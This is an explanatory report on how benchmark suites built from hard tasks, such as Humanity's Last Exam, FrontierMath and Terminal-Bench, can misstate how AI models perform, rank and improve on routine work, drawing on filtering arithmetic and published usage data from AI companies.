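# Why benchmark suites built from hard tasks can mislead about how AI models perform on routine tasks

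## What is a hard benchmark suite, and what could it get wrong about routine tasks?

A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Each model attempts every task, a person or a program marks the attempts, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. The suites that companies quote most prominently when they release a new model tend to be hard, meaning that their builders chose tasks that the leading models of the time often failed. Customers then use the same models for much more routine work.

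The gap between hard and routine tasks has become very large. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and that independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checkers by the following day. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a rival model, reports a score of 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems and also recommends the model for filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar.

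Someone who needs a meeting moved to Thursday, or the supplier, date and total copied from an invoice, wants to know whether the model will do that correctly, including for the next two hundred invoices. It isn't obvious how well the 98% predicts this. Perhaps any model that can do research mathematics can also read an invoice, or perhaps the two abilities have little to do with each other.

### Two hard suites, and the two ends of the scale

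Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected the questions from nearly a thousand specialists and rejected those that leading models could already answer. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay by one of the contributors, reports that models solved about 2% of the problems at launch. FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, has problems that a professional mathematician might work on or hand to a very gifted graduate student. Every answer must be a single exact number of some twenty digits or more, so that a computer can mark it.

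When Phan and colleagues first tested models on their exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Grok 2 scored 3.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1%. This is a floor effect, in which a test is so hard that scores bunch near zero and real differences between models don't show. The three models might differ a good deal at drafting letters, but nobody could learn that from these scores. Phan and colleagues warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress, because models sometimes guess the right answer.

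Scores can also bunch at the top, which is called a ceiling effect. FrontierMath's Tier 4 began as fifty problems, and Epoch AI expected that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a system built for mathematical research solved 23 of the 48 unpublished problems, a record in May 2026. A few months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a second version of the tier. On a set of fifty problems, 98% means one miss, so an even better model could hardly score higher. When the leading models reach this ceiling, researchers call the benchmark saturated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) defines saturation as the point where scores are so high that the test no longer distinguishes between models.

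So whether a suite counts as hard depends on the date. Epoch AI has already moved on to problems that nobody had solved. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) presents 68 significant questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. Humanity's Last Exam is partly solved. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and publishes a combined index of the results, now uses a refined 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond. The best model it tested in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68% on that version.

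### Hard for people, hard for models, and long

Both suites are hard, but the word covers several properties that need not go together.

A task is hard for people when few of them can do it, usually because it takes years of training. One example is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Expert validators score 81.2% on it, and the AI Index reports 93% accuracy for 2025 models. The questions have become fairly easy for models even though they are still hard for people.

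A task is hard for models if they often fail it, however easy or hard people find it. The AI Index compares an AI model's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with results on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks. People read the clocks correctly about 90% of the time, while the best model in March 2026 did so 50.6% of the time. When models got the time wrong, they were typically off by one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes an even simpler task, which is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Several models, from more than one company, miscounted.

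Length is something else again. A long task has many steps or a lot of material, and each part of it may be easy. The AI Index describes a finance benchmark, CorpFin, in which models answer questions about credit agreements that can run past 200 pages. Some of the questions only ask for a basic term of the contract. Length matters because small error rates accumulate. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result, then it completes a ten-step task 82% of the time and a fifty-step task 36% of the time. (This assumes that errors strike independently and that the model never catches its own mistakes. A model that checks its work will do better.)

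Routine, by contrast, describes a task that users commonly give to models and that a competent person does without special difficulty. Reading a clock face is easy for people, but it counts as routine only if users often ask models to do it. A routine task can still be hard for models. In MortgageTax, a benchmark reported in the AI Index, models extract the year, parcel number and county from real mortgage tax certificates and calculate the annual amount due. This is everyday work in an office that handles such certificates, but the best model in early 2026 scored 69.4%. Newer models may well do better, and the score combines copying with calculation, so it would be a poor guide to how today's models handle an invoice. It does show that we need separate evidence for whether a clerk can do a task and whether a model can.

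### How the mix of tasks makes the score

Suppose that someone sorts the tasks in a suite into easy, medium and hard. The shares of the three bands are the suite's difficulty distribution. A workload, which is the mix of tasks that a given group of users sends to a model, has a difficulty distribution too. In either case the model's overall score is a weighted average:

score = (share of easy tasks × success rate on easy tasks) + (share of medium tasks × success rate on medium tasks) + (share of hard tasks × success rate on hard tasks)

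In symbols, the suite's score is S = Σ w_d · p_d, where w_d is the share of tasks in difficulty band d, p_d is the model's success rate in that band, and the shares add up to 1. Whoever collects the tasks determines the shares, so a different collector could give the same model a very different score even if its success rate in each band stayed the same.

Suppose model A is very dependable on easy tasks but weak on hard ones. Model B is better than A at medium and hard tasks but makes mistakes more often on easy ones.

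| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of A | 99% | 80% | 20% | | |
| Success rate of B | 96% | 85% | 30% | | |
| Task shares in a hard suite | 5% | 25% | 70% | 39% | 47% |
| Task shares in an ordinary workload | 80% | 17% | 3% | 93.4% | 92.2% |

On the hard suite, A scores 0.05 × 99 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.70 × 20, or about 39%, and the same calculation gives 47% for B. On the ordinary workload, A scores 0.80 × 99 + 0.17 × 80 + 0.03 × 20, or 93.4%, and B scores 92.2%. Both models score more than 40 points lower on the hard suite than on the workload, and B ranks above A on the hard suite even though A does better on the workload.

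The ceiling effect again makes the 1.2-point gap on the workload look trivial. The gap looks larger when counted in failures, since A fails about 66 times in a thousand requests and B about 78. On the easy tasks alone, B fails four times as often as A.

Which model scores higher overall depends on the workload's mix of tasks. B scores 3 points lower than A on easy tasks, but 5 points higher on medium tasks and 10 points higher on hard ones. If medium tasks stay at 17% of the workload, A scores higher overall as long as hard tasks make up less than about 13%. A software team and a billing department could therefore both be right to choose different models, because their shares of hard tasks may differ.

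The same thing happens with published scores. HLE-Diamond contains equal numbers of reasoning and knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half, but on the knowledge half Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58% and GPT-6 Astra scores 50%. Their published totals are the averages of the two halves, 68% and 64%. If nine in ten questions had tested reasoning, the totals would have been 76% and about 75%, and Claude Opus 5.5's lead would have shrunk from four points to less than one.

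The same company's physics test shows how removing easier questions changes scores. The company began with 70 research-level questions and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models still solve the 30 discarded questions every time, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 78%. Dropping those questions makes it easier to tell the two models apart, since it widens the gap between them from 6 points to 11, but it also puts both scores below the models' average on the original 70 questions.

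The formula requires two conditions. First, the difficulty bands must not depend on the models being compared. If "easy" just means "the models got it right", success on easy tasks is high by definition. (Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, handles this more carefully by estimating difficulty and ability together on a continuous scale.) Second, a model must do as well on the easy tasks of a workload as on the easy tasks of a suite. This condition may fail badly. Moving a meeting is easy once the request is clear and the calendar is in order, but real requests leave out details, such as which of three people called Anna is meant. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) argues for testing on real work partly because such work requires models to gather context and use tools, while many benchmarks keep to tasks that are simple to grade.

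### Four possible errors

Someone who uses a hard suite to judge how models do on routine work could misjudge how well they perform, how they rank, how fast they are improving, or whether they fail on easy tasks. These errors are independent enough that each needs its own evidence.

A hard benchmark score can mislead a buyer in either direction about how well a model does routine tasks. Someone who concludes from model A's 39% that it fails most of the tasks people give it is far too pessimistic. But it may be too optimistic to assume from GPT-6 Astra's 98% that the model must do at least as well on anything more ordinary than research mathematics. Hong and colleagues gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The two top models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1,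 averaged 65%. These are skilled jobs rather than routine tasks, and a rubric score is not comparable with a percentage of right answers. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a hard mathematics score is a lower bound for office work.

The ranking can be wrong even when nobody misreads the level of the scores, as with A and B. For a company choosing between two suppliers, this may be the more expensive mistake, because the choice depends only on the ranking. Developers' product lines suggest that no single ranking suits everyone. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers one model for a customer's "hardest projects" and the other for "everyday work", though that division reflects cost and efficiency as well as accuracy.

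The weights in a hard suite distort measured progress as much as they distort scores. If a successor to model A raised its success on hard tasks from 20% to 50% and was otherwise identical, its score would rise by 21 points on the hard suite but only 0.9 points on the ordinary workload. A different successor that improved only on easy tasks, from 99% to 99.9%, would give users a tenth as many failures on the tasks they send most, yet its hard-suite score would rise by less than 0.05 points. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a user's impression that fits the first case. He finds Claude Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most household purposes, and would choose it for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one commentator's judgement and isn't based on measurements of household tasks.

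A hard suite may miss failures on easy tasks altogether. A suite of 1,000 tasks with the mix in the example has only 50 easy ones. A should fail about one of these in every two runs of the suite, and B about two in every run. In roughly one run in eight, B would make no mistakes on them. If the builders have filtered out easy tasks entirely, the easy share in the formula is zero, and A's success rate on such tasks could fall from 99% to 90% without changing its score. That fall would lower A's success rate on the ordinary workload by 7.2 points and more than double its failures. Perez-Cruz and Wang (2026), in *The Unreasonable Benchmark*, argue that tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath give little understanding of reliability in simple, everyday use. They propose a collection of basic questions that models get wrong. Kelly and colleagues built their exam for a similar purpose,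 but they kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Their exam is therefore useful for finding failures on easy tasks, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a user would meet one.

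## Why are benchmark suites made of hard tasks?

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had got wrong, and the builders of many well-known suites do something similar, mainly because a test no longer helps tell the leading models apart once they pass it. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting life cycle in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* Researchers create a benchmark for something that leading models can't yet do well, so the first scores are below 50%. Scores then rise and level off, often at around 90 to 95%. At that point, researchers call the benchmark saturated, attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions, and move on to something harder.

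By early 2025, leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and some developers had stopped reporting GSM8K scores when they released a model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score was 6.2% at publication, and models had passed 90% by January 2025. As models have improved, benchmarks have moved from school arithmetic to high-school and college problems and then to graduate science.

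Vendrow and colleagues checked fifteen older benchmarks by hand and found that the benchmarks were partly to blame for the last few errors models make. On most of them, more than half of the apparent failures came from label errors, meaning wrong or ambiguous reference answers. The rest were real mistakes, which showed up clearly once the researchers had made corrected "platinum" versions of the tests. They argue that benchmarks are retired before anyone examines these remaining errors, so developers have little reason to get from 95% to 100%. A research team may not mind much, but a billing department certainly would, because 95% accuracy means one wrong invoice in twenty.

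BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of reasoning tasks from 2022, has been made harder twice as models improved. Researchers first picked out a harder subset of 23 tasks, called BIG-Bench Hard. Leading models then passed 90% on that subset, and developers stopped reporting it. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced each of the 23 tasks with a more difficult one from the same area of reasoning. They tested the new tasks on two Google models, and made each task harder or swapped it for another until both models scored below 70%.

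This took some ingenuity. One of the old tasks asked whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" come out true. Kazemi and colleagues first tried much longer expressions, but the reference model wrote the expression as a line of Python code and still got the answers right. So they put sentences and sums in place of the words True and False. On the finished suite the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. (These are harmonic means, which a few very low task scores pull down sharply. The paper also gives plain accuracies of 23.9% and 54.2%.)

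Some of the replacement tasks are closer to ordinary work than the old ones, and others are further from it. One old task required simple operations on small, clean tables. Its replacement gives the model a large table in which a faulty program has overwritten some values with "ERROR", a separate list of the missing values, and a calculation to do on certain rows. Kazemi and colleagues point out that real problems usually come with a lot of text, while inputs in BIG-Bench Hard averaged only 700 characters. The new task is more realistic in that respect. But plenty of people want a simple sum from a clean table, and the suite no longer tests that.

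### How Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench choose their tasks

For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues automatically tested each question that specialists submitted on AI models before human reviewers saw it. Every question went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to two other versions of o1. If a question had a single exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. On multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, since it might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check. Reviewers with graduate degrees then refined and selected questions in two rounds, which led to the 2,500 in the exam.

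The organisers also offered contributors $5,000 for each of the best fifty questions and $500 for each of the next five hundred. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, they encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for instance by adding answer choices. Experts who wanted a prize therefore had a strong incentive to keep looking for questions that the models would get wrong.

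Even so, scores rose quickly. The best score at launch was about 8%, from o1. Stanford HAI reports a gain of 30 percentage points in one year and notes that tests meant to stay challenging for years now saturate in months. By 12 February 2026 the record was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), close to the 50% that Phan and colleagues had thought plausible by the end of 2025. The highest score so far appears to be 74.2%, reported on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* for a model released in November 2026. The launch tests didn't include tools, but that model could use them, so they may account for some of the rise. Phan and colleagues have planned a successor, HLE-Rolling, which they intend to update regularly as models approach the ceiling of the original.

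Terminal-Bench tests AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The agent gets a written instruction and a computer it controls by typing commands, and a program checks the result. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* dates the first version to May 2025, a harder second version to November 2025, and a new set of tasks, version 3.0, to July 2026. The first version didn't stay hard for long. In June 2025, Terminal-Bench announced that one agent had solved 52% of it.

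In their call for contributions to version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team asked for tasks that the best models would solve at most 30% of the time at release. They also wanted each task to be work that somebody would pay a person to do. Bercovich (2026), one of the project's reviewers, quotes another rule in the guide *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, which is that a task is too easy if an average undergraduate could solve it in under a few days. Writing a simple compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, is too easy by this standard. The rules therefore require realistic work but exclude nearly everything this report calls routine. The best model solved 34.4% of the 74 tasks in the finished set, slightly above the target.

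Task writers can meet such a target by cheating a little. In a later guide, *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) lists difficulty among the conditions for accepting a task, but complains that many writers start with a prompt that works and delete words until the model fails. Bercovich argues that this doesn't really make the task hard, because the model is only missing a fact that the writer left out. To check for this, the guide recommends putting the missing detail back in. If the task then goes from very hard to very easy, it was only testing for one missing sentence. *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0* (Romero Calvo, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a related check, in which reviewers read the record of each failed run and keep a task only if the agent lacked a real ability.

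Bercovich also wants to keep out what the earlier guide calls clerical difficulty. For example, an agent might solve the problem but put a dollar sign in a field where the checking program accepts only a plain number. Bercovich agrees that models should get formatting right every time, but says that Terminal-Bench exists to measure something else. This seems reasonable for a test of advanced engineering, but it means that a well-made hard suite deliberately leaves out errors like the stray dollar sign, which matter to someone feeding invoices into an accounts program.

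Builders also remove tasks after release. In August 2026 the Terminal-Bench team dropped eight tasks for version 4.0, two of them because every latest-generation model had solved them in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis used a similar rule to shorten its physics test. There is better evidence that models are dependable on consistently solved tasks like these than on any others.

### What selecting on failure does to scores

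Suppose a benchmark builder has a pool of 1,000 tasks. A model has a 90% chance of success on each of 500 tasks and a 10% chance on each of the other 500, so it averages 50% on the pool. The builder runs the model once on every task and keeps the tasks the model fails.

| | Tasks in the pool | Failed once and kept | Expected right on a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks (90% success) | 500 | 50 | 45 |
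| Harder tasks (10% success) | 500 | 450 | 45 |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 500 | 90 |

The model scored 0% on the kept tasks during filtering, because the builder kept only tasks the model failed. When the same model takes the finished test, it gets about 90 of the 500 tasks right, or 18%, even though it has not improved. Fifty of the easier tasks got into the test because the model happened to fail them during filtering, and it now solves most of them. It also happens to solve some of the harder ones.

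Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If someone picks cases for an extreme result that was partly due to luck, the next result will tend to be closer to the average. Here the result moves only part of the way back to the average, from 0% to 18% rather than to 50%, because the filter also selected tasks that really are harder, as the builder intended.

In general, if μ is the model's average success rate on the pool and σ² is the variance of its success rates across tasks, then

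expected retest score = μ − σ² / (1 − μ)

In the example μ is 0.5 and σ² is 0.16, which gives 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. If instead every task had a 50% chance of success, σ² would be zero and the retest score would return to 50%, because the model would have failed the selected tasks only by chance.

Repeating the trial removes most of the luck. If the builder keeps only tasks that the model fails twice, about 5 easier tasks and 405 harder ones remain, and the expected retest score falls to 11%. With more trials it approaches 10%, the true success rate on the harder tasks. Bercovich advises running agents on a doubtful task in batches of five, which would catch most of the easier tasks that a model failed by chance.

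Phan and colleagues saw the same effect in their exam. The models used to filter the questions should have scored 0% on exact-answer questions, but on the finished exam GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models' answers, and chose to keep such questions rather than filter repeatedly. So neither the 0% in the filter nor the low score on the exam estimates how often a model could answer the questions that specialists first thought of. Measuring that would require testing the model on the unfiltered pool.

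Filtering lowers the score of the model used to filter more than it lowers its rivals' scores. Suppose a second model is equally good on the pool, also succeeding 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, but one task in five is difficult for only one of the two models. On the 500 kept tasks, the second model should get about 31% right, while the first gets 18%, because the test consists largely of the first model's weak spots and the second model shares only some of them. If exactly the same tasks were difficult for both models, both would score 18% on the retest.

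Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four sets of questions about language and common sense with each of 18 language models in turn. They trained simple classifiers on the filter model's internal representation of the questions and dropped a question if enough of the classifiers got it right. The stronger the filter model, the lower all the models' scores became. On one set, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Models built on the same base as the filter model did much worse than they would have otherwise.

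The rankings also became unstable. The strongest filters left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45% on the two sets of sentence pairs, so a few questions could change the order. Phang and colleagues urge researchers to remember these problems when they compare models, but they don't conclude that builders should give up filtering.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, shows a similar pattern. Its builders removed the questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then wrote more questions in the same style without filtering them. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) finds that two GPT-3 models do significantly better on the unfiltered questions. This fits the arithmetic, though the unfiltered questions may be easier for every model.

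The size of the penalty is hard to judge for Humanity's Last Exam. Grok 2 wasn't in the filter and still scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were, but it may have been a weaker model. The models that did best at launch were newer than most of those in the filter, so their higher scores could come from greater ability, escaping the filter, or both. The penalty also matters less over time, because few people choosing a model in late 2026 are considering older models from the filter, such as GPT-4o.

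Faulty questions are a longer-lasting problem. Suppose that 30 questions in a pool of 1,000 have the wrong reference answer, and that a model gets 80% of the other 970 right. A filter that keeps only the questions the model fails will keep 194 sound questions and nearly all of the 30 faulty ones, because correct answers to the faulty ones are marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 3% to about 13%. Phang and colleagues found a similar effect in their data, where filtering kept a disproportionate number of questions on which the human annotators had disagreed.

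Phan and colleagues used reviewers to guard against this, but told them they didn't have to verify a full solution if it would take more than five minutes. They later paid for reports of errors and had students work through samples of the questions. After these audits, they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public exam's answers. Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, and the rate on a set of health and science questions rose from 18% to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement. But the disagreement suggests that a model might fail some of the hardest-looking questions for reasons that have little to do with their difficulty.

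Bowman and Dahl (2021) are harsher in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, arguing that building a test from questions current models get wrong ensures low scores but obscures the abilities the test should measure. This seems too strong for Humanity's Last Exam, where scores have risen from 8% to over 70% with later models. That could hardly have happened if the exam were mostly noise. But their argument holds up well as a warning about what the low first scores mean.

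### Why builders and companies want hard suites anyway

Hard suites separate the leading models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected edition of the second version, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%. The Terminal-Bench team reports 33.8% and 21.1% for the same two models on version 3.0, so the gap grew from 4.9 points to 12.7, or from roughly four tasks to nine. A company that wants the better model for difficult engineering learns much more from the version 3.0 comparison.

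Running a suite also costs money, which is a reason not to fill it with tasks that every model passes. Snorkel AI lists a cost of $9,600 for one model's run on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Adding several hundred easy tasks would raise that cost and add very little information about which model is strongest.

Harder tests also usually stay useful for longer. Models can still improve their scores on Humanity's Last Exam almost two years after its release, while Terminal-Bench's builders needed a new set of tasks eight months after version 2.0. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) is designed to avoid a ceiling altogether. Models construct mathematical objects, and a program compares the quality of each object with the best published result or another baseline. A model that beats the published result scores above 1, with no upper limit. Nine models have tried 69 problems, and none has yet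 beaten any of the 30 published records. Partial credit still separates the models, so the exam also avoids a floor effect.

Governments and safety researchers have another use for hard tasks, which is to find out when a model first becomes able to do something new, especially if it could be dangerous. They can't learn this from a test that models passed two years ago. Phan and colleagues offer their exam as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers discussing the course of AI development and its risks. The rise from 8% to 48% was useful for this purpose. Phan and colleagues also say that even a high score wouldn't show that a model can do research on its own, because the exam consists of closed questions with known answers.

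Companies also have commercial reasons for making hard tasks, and they state some of them openly. Scale AI, which sells data for training and testing models, contributed more tasks to Terminal-Bench 3.0 than any other organisation. In the company's announcement, Romero Calvo and colleagues write that a nearly solved benchmark "stops telling you much" and that the most useful thing about a difficult task is that it shows where an agent breaks. The announcement ends by inviting people who train or evaluate agents to request sample tasks. Such customers pay for tasks that models fail, because a developer can train the next model on those failures. According to Bercovich, the growing market for test environments also puts pressure on task authors to deliver quickly, often without thoroughly checking the automatic marking.

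The laboratories also pay for some of this work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the sponsors of Terminal-Bench 3.0, and OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have given grants to support the leaderboard runs for version 4.0. The tasks and corrections are public, and nothing suggests that the sponsors influenced the results. But these companies compete over whose model is strongest, and a suite on which all their models score 99% would do little to show that.

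Hard suites also help AI developers sell their most expensive models. Anthropic presents Claude Fable 5.2 as a model for "the hardest knowledge work and coding problems" and supports this with a long table of difficult benchmarks, most of which the model leads. Further down the same page, the company recommends that customers start with Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work.

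## What do people ask models to do, and how difficult is it?

The ordinary workload in the first section's example consisted mostly of easy tasks, but those proportions were only illustrative. AI companies now publish a good deal about what people ask their models to do, but they mostly sort the requests by topic, which is a poor guide to difficulty. A request for help with a spreadsheet, for example, could involve a minute of work or a week of it.

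The answer also depends on whose requests we count. People typing questions into a chatbot at home ask for different things than office workers do, or than programmers who hand jobs to coding agents do. Many companies also have software that calls a model automatically through a developer interface, or API.

### Consumer chat

The best-known study of consumer use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by OpenAI researchers and a Harvard economist. They drew 1.58 million messages at random from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Automated classifiers sorted the messages, and the researchers validated the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, according to Grounding Page. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that about 29% of messages were requests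 for practical guidance, 24% were requests for information and 24% were about writing. Tutoring, which counts as practical guidance, made up about 10% of all messages.

OpenAI now updates such figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from personal accounts, free and paid, between July 2024 and September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical advice still leads with 28.1% and that coding help has fallen to 4.6%. Work requests have fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). About one in five messages are requests for information, but Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Data* that this share has grown less than in earlier data. The old and new series may count messages differently, so comparing figures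 within one series is safer than comparing across the two.

Few of these requests look like questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A workout plan has no single exact answer, and neither do most requests for help with decisions. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that requests for help with decisions make up 21.6% of Americans' work use of ChatGPT. The difficulty of such a task depends on the standard we set. Most people could give a friend passable advice about choosing a health plan, but giving good advice, which would account for the friend's medicines and budget, is closer to a skilled job.

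OpenAI's figures exclude company accounts and its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI warns that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use, so we need other data for those uses.

### Offices, coding agents and automated calls

For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) sampled a million conversations from the chatbot Claude.ai and a million API records, all from one week in November 2025. They used Claude to match each one to a task in O*NET, a US government database of job tasks. Computing tasks, most of them coding, made up a third of the conversations and nearly half of the API records. The two companies define their categories differently, but the gap between Claude.ai's third and ChatGPT's 4.6% is probably too large for definitions to explain. An estimate of the ordinary workload based on one company's logs will mostly reflect that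 company's customers.

The API records include invoice and calendar tasks like those in the first section. Office and administrative tasks made up 13% of the records, up three percentage points since August 2025. Specific requests included sorting emails into set categories (0.23% of records), building and maintaining systems for processing invoices (0.24%), and scheduling meetings and appointments (0.16%). Even the ten most common O*NET tasks together covered only 32% of the API records and 24% of the conversations.

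Office workers use chat as well. In the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced, both in ordinary chat and in Cowork, an agent for general work. Work conversations most often led to documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%).

People can also do the same job differently in different products. When they write a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. Most benchmarks also give the model one instruction and wait for the result, so they resemble these Claude Code sessions more than the conversations in chat or Cowork. A chat user can catch a misunderstanding in the second round, before it does any harm.

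### Which common uses have a benchmark?

In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) worked out what people use models for and then checked whether the benchmarks that companies report test those uses.

Miller and Tang started from a Danish study of more than 18,000 workers in 11 occupations. The study had used GPT-3.5 and human checks to judge which of 66 job tasks an average worker could do in half the time with ChatGPT. Miller and Tang took the tasks with large potential time savings (they give the number as 21 in one place and 32 in another). Each grouped the tasks independently, then they discussed the groups until they agreed on six kinds of use.

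Miller and Tang tested the six uses against a dataset of more than four million Claude prompts that Anthropic had matched to job tasks. The 100 most frequent tasks covered just over half of the prompts. Every one of the 100 tasks fitted at least one use, and Miller and Tang wrote an example prompt for each pairing to make sure it was plausible.

They then listed about twenty benchmarks from the release notes of seven developers and matched each one to the use it tested most directly. They judged the benchmarks by five criteria: whether the prompts resemble real requests, whether the answers are verifiably correct, whether the scoring rewards clear writing, whether the content is broad enough, and whether anyone measures the time or effort saved. The table gives their results, with examples from Miller's own summary, the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?*

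| Use | Example | Share of use among the top 100 tasks | Benchmarks found by Miller and Tang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | Finding out why code won't run | 65.1% | Several coding suites |
| Reviewing work | Checking a report for tone and clarity | 58.9% | None in wide use |
| Generation | Writing a product description for a shop | 25.5% | Two, from a wider search |
| Information retrieval | Asking who wrote *Macbeth* | 16.6% | Several |
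| Summarisation | Reducing an article to three points | 16.6% | Two |
| Data structuring | Converting a reference list to another style | 4.0% | None in wide use |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because one task can involve several uses. The companies' benchmarks covered only three of the six uses. Miller and Tang compared the leading models of May 2025 on the four uses that had a suitable benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 came first in three of them.

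The lack of benchmarks for reviewing work seems the most serious gap, though the 58.9% figure overstates it. The dataset includes many requests to fix bugs in existing software, which Miller and Tang count as both technical assistance and reviewing. SWE-bench tests a very similar task, since it has models fix bugs reported in real software projects. The gap is much clearer for prose, because none of the benchmarks they listed tested whether a model can improve the tone of a letter.

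The way they found the six uses was also biased. They started with tasks on which ChatGPT already seemed likely to save time, so work that was beyond the models of the day was unlikely to appear. Miller's summary that few users ever ask for help with high-school mathematics goes too far. Tutoring makes up a tenth of ChatGPT messages, and Appel and colleagues classed 19% of Claude.ai conversations as coursework. School questions are a real part of the workload, even if GSM8K and MATH gave them too much weight.

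Several newer benchmarks cover office work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines three of them and finds that their scoring checks less than the job requires. In one task from APEX-SWE, an agent must upload a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the agent's script runs and writes a non-empty file to the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with the original list. Hua and colleagues audited all 25 public tasks of this type and found 13 in which an agent could alter the source data and still pass, so passing those 13 does not show that the records were copied correctly.

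### How difficult are the requests?

Miller and Tang classify what people want without rating how hard it is. Appel and colleagues come closer to measuring how difficulty is distributed. They had Claude estimate, for each conversation or API record, how long a competent professional would need without AI, how long the work took with AI, and whether Claude succeeded.

| | All Claude.ai conversations | Software development on Claude.ai | Personal life management on Claude.ai | API records |
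|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 46% | 64% | 17% | 74% |
| Average time without AI | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average time with AI | 15 minutes | 16 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude judged successful | 67% | 61% | 78% | 49% |

Ordinary use is easy by one measure. Claude estimated that users could have done 88% of the Claude.ai tasks on their own, and 96% of those in personal life management. This depends on the user, since a programmer can fix a program that most people couldn't. A reader would need about 12 years of schooling to understand the average prompt, so most requests are far below the level of GPQA Diamond or FrontierMath.

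But many of the tasks are not short. An average of 3.1 hours could come from ten tasks of about three hours each, or from nine ten-minute tasks and one that takes nearly 30 hours. We can't tell from the average alone which is closer to the actual workload.

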